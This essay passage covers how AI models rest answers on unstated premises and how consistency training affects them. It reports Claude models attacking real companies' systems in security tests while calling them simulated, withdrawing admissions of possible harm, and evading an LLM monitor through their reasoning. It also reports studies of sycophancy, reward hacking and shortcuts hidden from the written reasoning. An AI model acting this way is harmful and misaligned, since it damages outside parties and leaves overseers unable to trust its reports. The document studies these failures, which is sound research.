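Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the models' average accuracy and average C3, and found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models were consistent but did badly. They call such questions "biased" and suspect that the models share misconceptions about them. Checks based on consistency can't catch a mistake that the models make consistently. Semantic collapse causes the same problem when every program rests on the same wrong reading of a request.

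The definition also gives the calibrated sampler described earlier a perfect C3 of 1, even though its answers often conflict. In practice, two sets of 30 samples will differ slightly by chance, and differ more when the answers are more varied, so the measured score may still reflect some of this conflict.

A high score supports the claim that the model's answers barely change across contexts like those in the test. It doesn't show that the answers are true, as Wu and colleagues warn, or that they would stay the same in untested kinds of context. It doesn't verify the premises either, because C3 compares final answers. For example, GPT-4o gave the right conclusion about Zhao E in several samples while describing her as a different person. A low score is more informative. If a question has one correct answer and an irrelevant sentence changes how often the model gives it, the model is wrong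 at least some of the time, so a reviewer has good reason to look at that question first.

### "This is a simulation"

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

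The prompt established that the exercise was a simulation, but not that the systems Claude could reach outside the exercise were simulated too. Evidence against that second premise grew as the runs went on.

The first three incidents involved six runs, found in a search of about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. That is roughly one run in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 59 of the runs at random would have had about a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing one of the six.

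The models did not all rely on the same premise. Claude Mythos 5 treated the internet it had reached as simulated, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but believed the company was part of the exercise. These were different models with different tasks, so the contrast isn't evidence that one model's premises change between samples. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one test, and Anthropic describes those runs as largely similar.

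Replays of a third model, used only for internal research, did differ. It had tested whether its surroundings were real and concluded that they were a replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model concluded in 75 per cent of replays that it was in a simulation. Later in the original run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but in replays from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. A reviewer who read only the original run might have concluded that the model stops when it notices a real victim.

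Anthropic also showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during its incident to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the conversation. These instances judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly reached that judgment for only 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the separate instances had to give a verdict, whereas Mythos 5 didn't address the question for 27 per cent of its actions. Mythos 5 had also been told that it was in a simulation, which gave it a reason to expect one. But it called the results simulated for the remaining 72 per cent, and a mistaken instruction doesn't justify dismissing that much evidence.

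Anthropic paused copies of the run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, but the answers did not establish what it believed. The share of replies acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as private. When the model acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the acknowledgement in 56 per cent of cases. In one exchange, it estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

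Anthropic concludes that when a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. That follows only if the model held the same belief when it gave both answers. The second question might have changed the model's estimate, or the model might have had no settled estimate to report.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent, so its stated premise did not seem to guide its actions over that range. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from using its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it searched for a simulated alternative.

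The stated premise also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 1 per cent when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

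Later simulated tests suggest that the premise still affects how models act. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only in runs where they had said that the environment was a simulation. Because they were right, it is hard to predict how they would act in a real system that they mistook for a simulated one.

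Opus 4.7's behaviour depended much more on whether it had permission than on further evidence that the company was real. It engaged with the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays without that evidence and 67 per cent with it. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, mostly reading without changing anything, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. The effect of such messages can fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets came last in its prompt, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

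## Making premises explicit and training for consistency

The bank with thousands of login programs has alternatives to reviewing them afterwards. The model could ask about choices the prompt leaves open before it writes a program, or it could write the program and list its assumptions. Its developer could also train it to give consistent answers to related prompts.

### Asking first or stating assumptions

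Before answering, a model might generate questions for the user, such as how to store passwords and whether sessions should survive a restart. The replies become part of the prompt, so these choices are no longer background premises. This works only for questions the user can answer. Somebody who has never heard of MD5 can't say whether to use it, and no user can say whether P = NP. The user also has to answer the questions before seeing any result, even those about details they don't care about.

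Models often don't ask clarifying questions unless trained to. Wu describes a benchmark, HumanEvalComm, on which models usually wrote code without asking about ambiguous or incomplete requirements. Some tools ask only when samples disagree, so, as Richter and Papadakis found, they ask nothing when every sample gives the same wrong program.

Wu prefers stating assumptions to asking clarifying questions, because a list records what the program does, while a question concerns what might matter. The user gets the program immediately and corrects only what is wrong. In the login example, the developer accepts four of the five assumptions and changes MD5 to bcrypt. To produce the list, Wu's tool shows a model the prompt and the finished code, then asks for every design decision the prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. The model works from the code, so it doesn't have to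 report the assumptions it made while writing it. The list will still omit some assumptions and invent others, given how often extractors miss premises.

Lists of assumptions take time to read. At Wu's average of 3.8 assumptions per task, a thousand programs come with 3,800 assumptions, most of them about inputs, errors, formats and speed. A reader could easily skip the one about passwords. Sorting by the severity rating on each entry could move that one to the top, but a model that treats MD5 as adequate may rate it as minor. A list also comes too late if the model has already acted on its assumptions, so a model should check with the user before doing something like deleting customer records.

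Neither remedy makes the model choose the same premise next time. The bank could still receive one program that uses bcrypt and another that uses MD5, both correctly labelled.

### A score for groups of answers

Most training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a contradiction between two answers that look fine on their own. Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for groups of answers to related prompts. A developer specifies a relation *R* between the prompts and a relation *S* that should then hold between the answers. For paraphrases, *R* is "these mean the same" and *S* is "these give the same answer". The score φ is −1 if *R* holds and *S* doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the weights θ that maximise

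*L*(θ) + λ E[φ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)]

where *L* is the usual objective, such as how well the model reproduces good answers, the *x*s are the related prompts and the *y*s are sampled answers to them. E is the average over samples, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Training still needs the usual objective because a model can satisfy the consistency objective φ trivially. For example, it could answer "yes" to everything, which is consistent across paraphrases, or decline every question and so never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues suggest either training on both objectives at once or training for consistency afterwards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

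A reversed question shows how the two terms interact. Suppose river A is longer than river B. A model says yes with probability *a* to "Is A longer than B?" and with probability *b* to "Is B longer than A?", and otherwise says no. Here *R* is "one question reverses the other" and *S* is "the answers are not both yes and not both no". Answering "unknown" never breaks this rule. The model breaks it when it says yes twice or no twice, so its average score is

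E[φ] = −[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, this is −(0.72 + 0.02) = −0.74. If *L* is the share of correct answers, then *L* = (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55.

| Model's behaviour | Share correct | Consistency score | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes 90% of the time, and 80% when reversed | 0.55 | −0.74 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| Always yes | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | −0.50 |
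| Always "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike a paraphrase, the reversed question reveals a model that always says yes. But the consistency score is the same for a model that is always right, always wrong or always silent, and only the share of correct answers distinguishes them. With λ at 1, the model in the first row could raise its total by becoming wrong every time. On an open question, nobody can compute the share of correct answers, so this training would reward consistent answers equally on either side.

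Scoring only the yes-or-no answers also doesn't train the premises behind them. The model could answer both questions correctly while giving river A a different length each time. To train the premises, a judge would have to compare the lengths stated in the two answers. Pres and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, and argue that spotting an inconsistency is easier than writing a consistent answer. Their argument is plausible for two stated lengths, but less so for a premise that appears only as a line of code.

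### Ignoring the user's opinion

The best-tested kind of consistency training concerns sycophancy. In 2024 Chua and colleagues introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which works as follows:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4".
2. The researchers add an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. They train the model to give its answer from the first step to the longer prompt.

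Nobody has to write an example answer or know the correct one. If the answers in the first step are ordinary random samples, training would ideally produce a model that gives each answer as often with the cue as without it. A calibrated sampler could therefore keep its uncertainty, which the pairwise score above would penalise.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared BCT with their own method, *activation consistency training* (ACT). ACT trains the model so that its activations on the longer prompt match those on the plain one, over the text that both prompts share at the end. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the longer one. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying activations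 from only one layer raised it to 65 per cent.

They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of questions in which the user preferred a wrong option, then tested them on different questions. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally. BCT did not reduce accuracy on the plain questions, and it raised it by about two standard errors on the two 27-billion-parameter models. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than BCT on both measures, apart from one tie, so it matters that the targets come from the model being trained.

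The experiment used Gemini with its reasoning turned off, so the result may not carry over to models that reason first. The method also depends on a developer deciding what is irrelevant. A user's preference for option A is irrelevant to what 2 + 2 equals. But when a user asking for help with a will writes "I think Belgian law applies to me", that is evidence about where they live, and a model trained to ignore it would give worse advice.

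### Admitting what changed the answer

A developer can train a model to say that a cue affected its answer, instead of stopping the cue from affecting it. Hase and Potts (2026) aim to do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave a model questions with cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and also asked each question without the cue. A second model read the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue and predicted the first model's answer to the version without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to describe the cue's influence. They then trained the first model towards the successful rewrites and away from the originals.

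A monitor read the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, it detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Prompting models to reason faithfully helped much less. The training usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

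The trained model can still follow the cue. In one example, a woman eats the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this wasn't wrong. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the suggestion. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer. If the company shows users the reasoning, they can now see which norm the model set aside and why.

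The gains were narrow. Hase and Potts measured detection with a score that combines the share of influenced answers a monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues towards an option, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against one. A separate experiment replaced the cues with related questions, made for example by changing "most" to "least", which is closer to testing a background premise. The simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. In two of the four subjects, they improved because the answers became more predictable, not because the reasoning became more informative. Training on cues did not help with related questions, nor did training on related questions help with cues.

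### Becoming consistently wrong

Suppose a model uses MD5 in 70 per cent of its login programs. A developer draws three programs per prompt, takes the majority method as the target, and trains the model until it reproduces the targets. The share that use MD5 becomes

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A second round raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.96. The bank's programs now rarely conflict, and nearly all of them are weak. Resampling might have revealed the problem earlier, but the samples will now usually agree.

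Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for this kind of effect in open models that they had first trained to misbehave. Some had learned *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Others gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples, which is called *emergent misalignment*. A third group confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour after BCT and ACT, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

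| Misbehaviour | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The rise in sycophancy after BCT could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs, but ACT reduced it in only 2. Five other methods, which train a model on answers the model itself has selected, scored or revised, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

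This seems to contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, but the two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions were usually free of sycophancy. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, and Africa and Mani suggest that these models' answers to plain prompts were sycophantic too. That explanation is incomplete, because their sample plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with. The sycophancy would have to take another form, such as praise. The type of model also mattered. Across the five methods based on a model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and barely changed in the versions trained to follow instructions, so the danger for an ordinary chat model may be small.

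Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Their control experiment supports only part of this. Training models on their own most likely answers, with no consistency check, also reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, so some of the benefit may come from retraining on self-written text. The same control left sycophancy almost unchanged, whereas having models revise their own drafts raised it by 7.8 points. As a side effect, average compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1 on a separate test, rose from 0.003 to 0.113.

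If the proposal is right, training would remove the background premises that vary between samples, which reviewers can already find by resampling, but it would reinforce the premises that every sample shares.

Pres and colleagues raise a more speculative concern that a model trained to be consistent everywhere might learn a stable representation of itself. This could help it recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee, and that evaluators should keep testing for deception either way.

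### Pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

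If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. That is much less than the drop in vocabulary, so the model may also have described its shortcuts more briefly or in other words. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This was one small run and not part of any production model, but the comparison makes that pressure the most likely cause.

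Google's run concerned shortcuts, so we can only infer whether stated premises would disappear in the same way. Suppose a developer penalises programs that come with the note "assumes MD5 is adequate". If the penalty depends only on the note, the model can avoid it equally well by switching to bcrypt or by leaving out the note. A judge that compares stated premises across answers creates the same incentive. It can't find conflicts between unstated premises, so stating none would be another trivial solution.

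The risk should be smaller where the premise is visible in the output itself. A checker can find MD5 in the code whether or not the model mentions it, so the developer can penalise the code without penalising the note. If the model stops writing "assuming you live in France" in its advice on a will, a checker has no such evidence of the premise. In that case the developer could follow Hase and Potts and reward the statement for being accurate, whatever the premise. If the model says that its advice assumes France, adding "I live in Belgium" to the prompt should change the advice, and adding "I live in France" should not.
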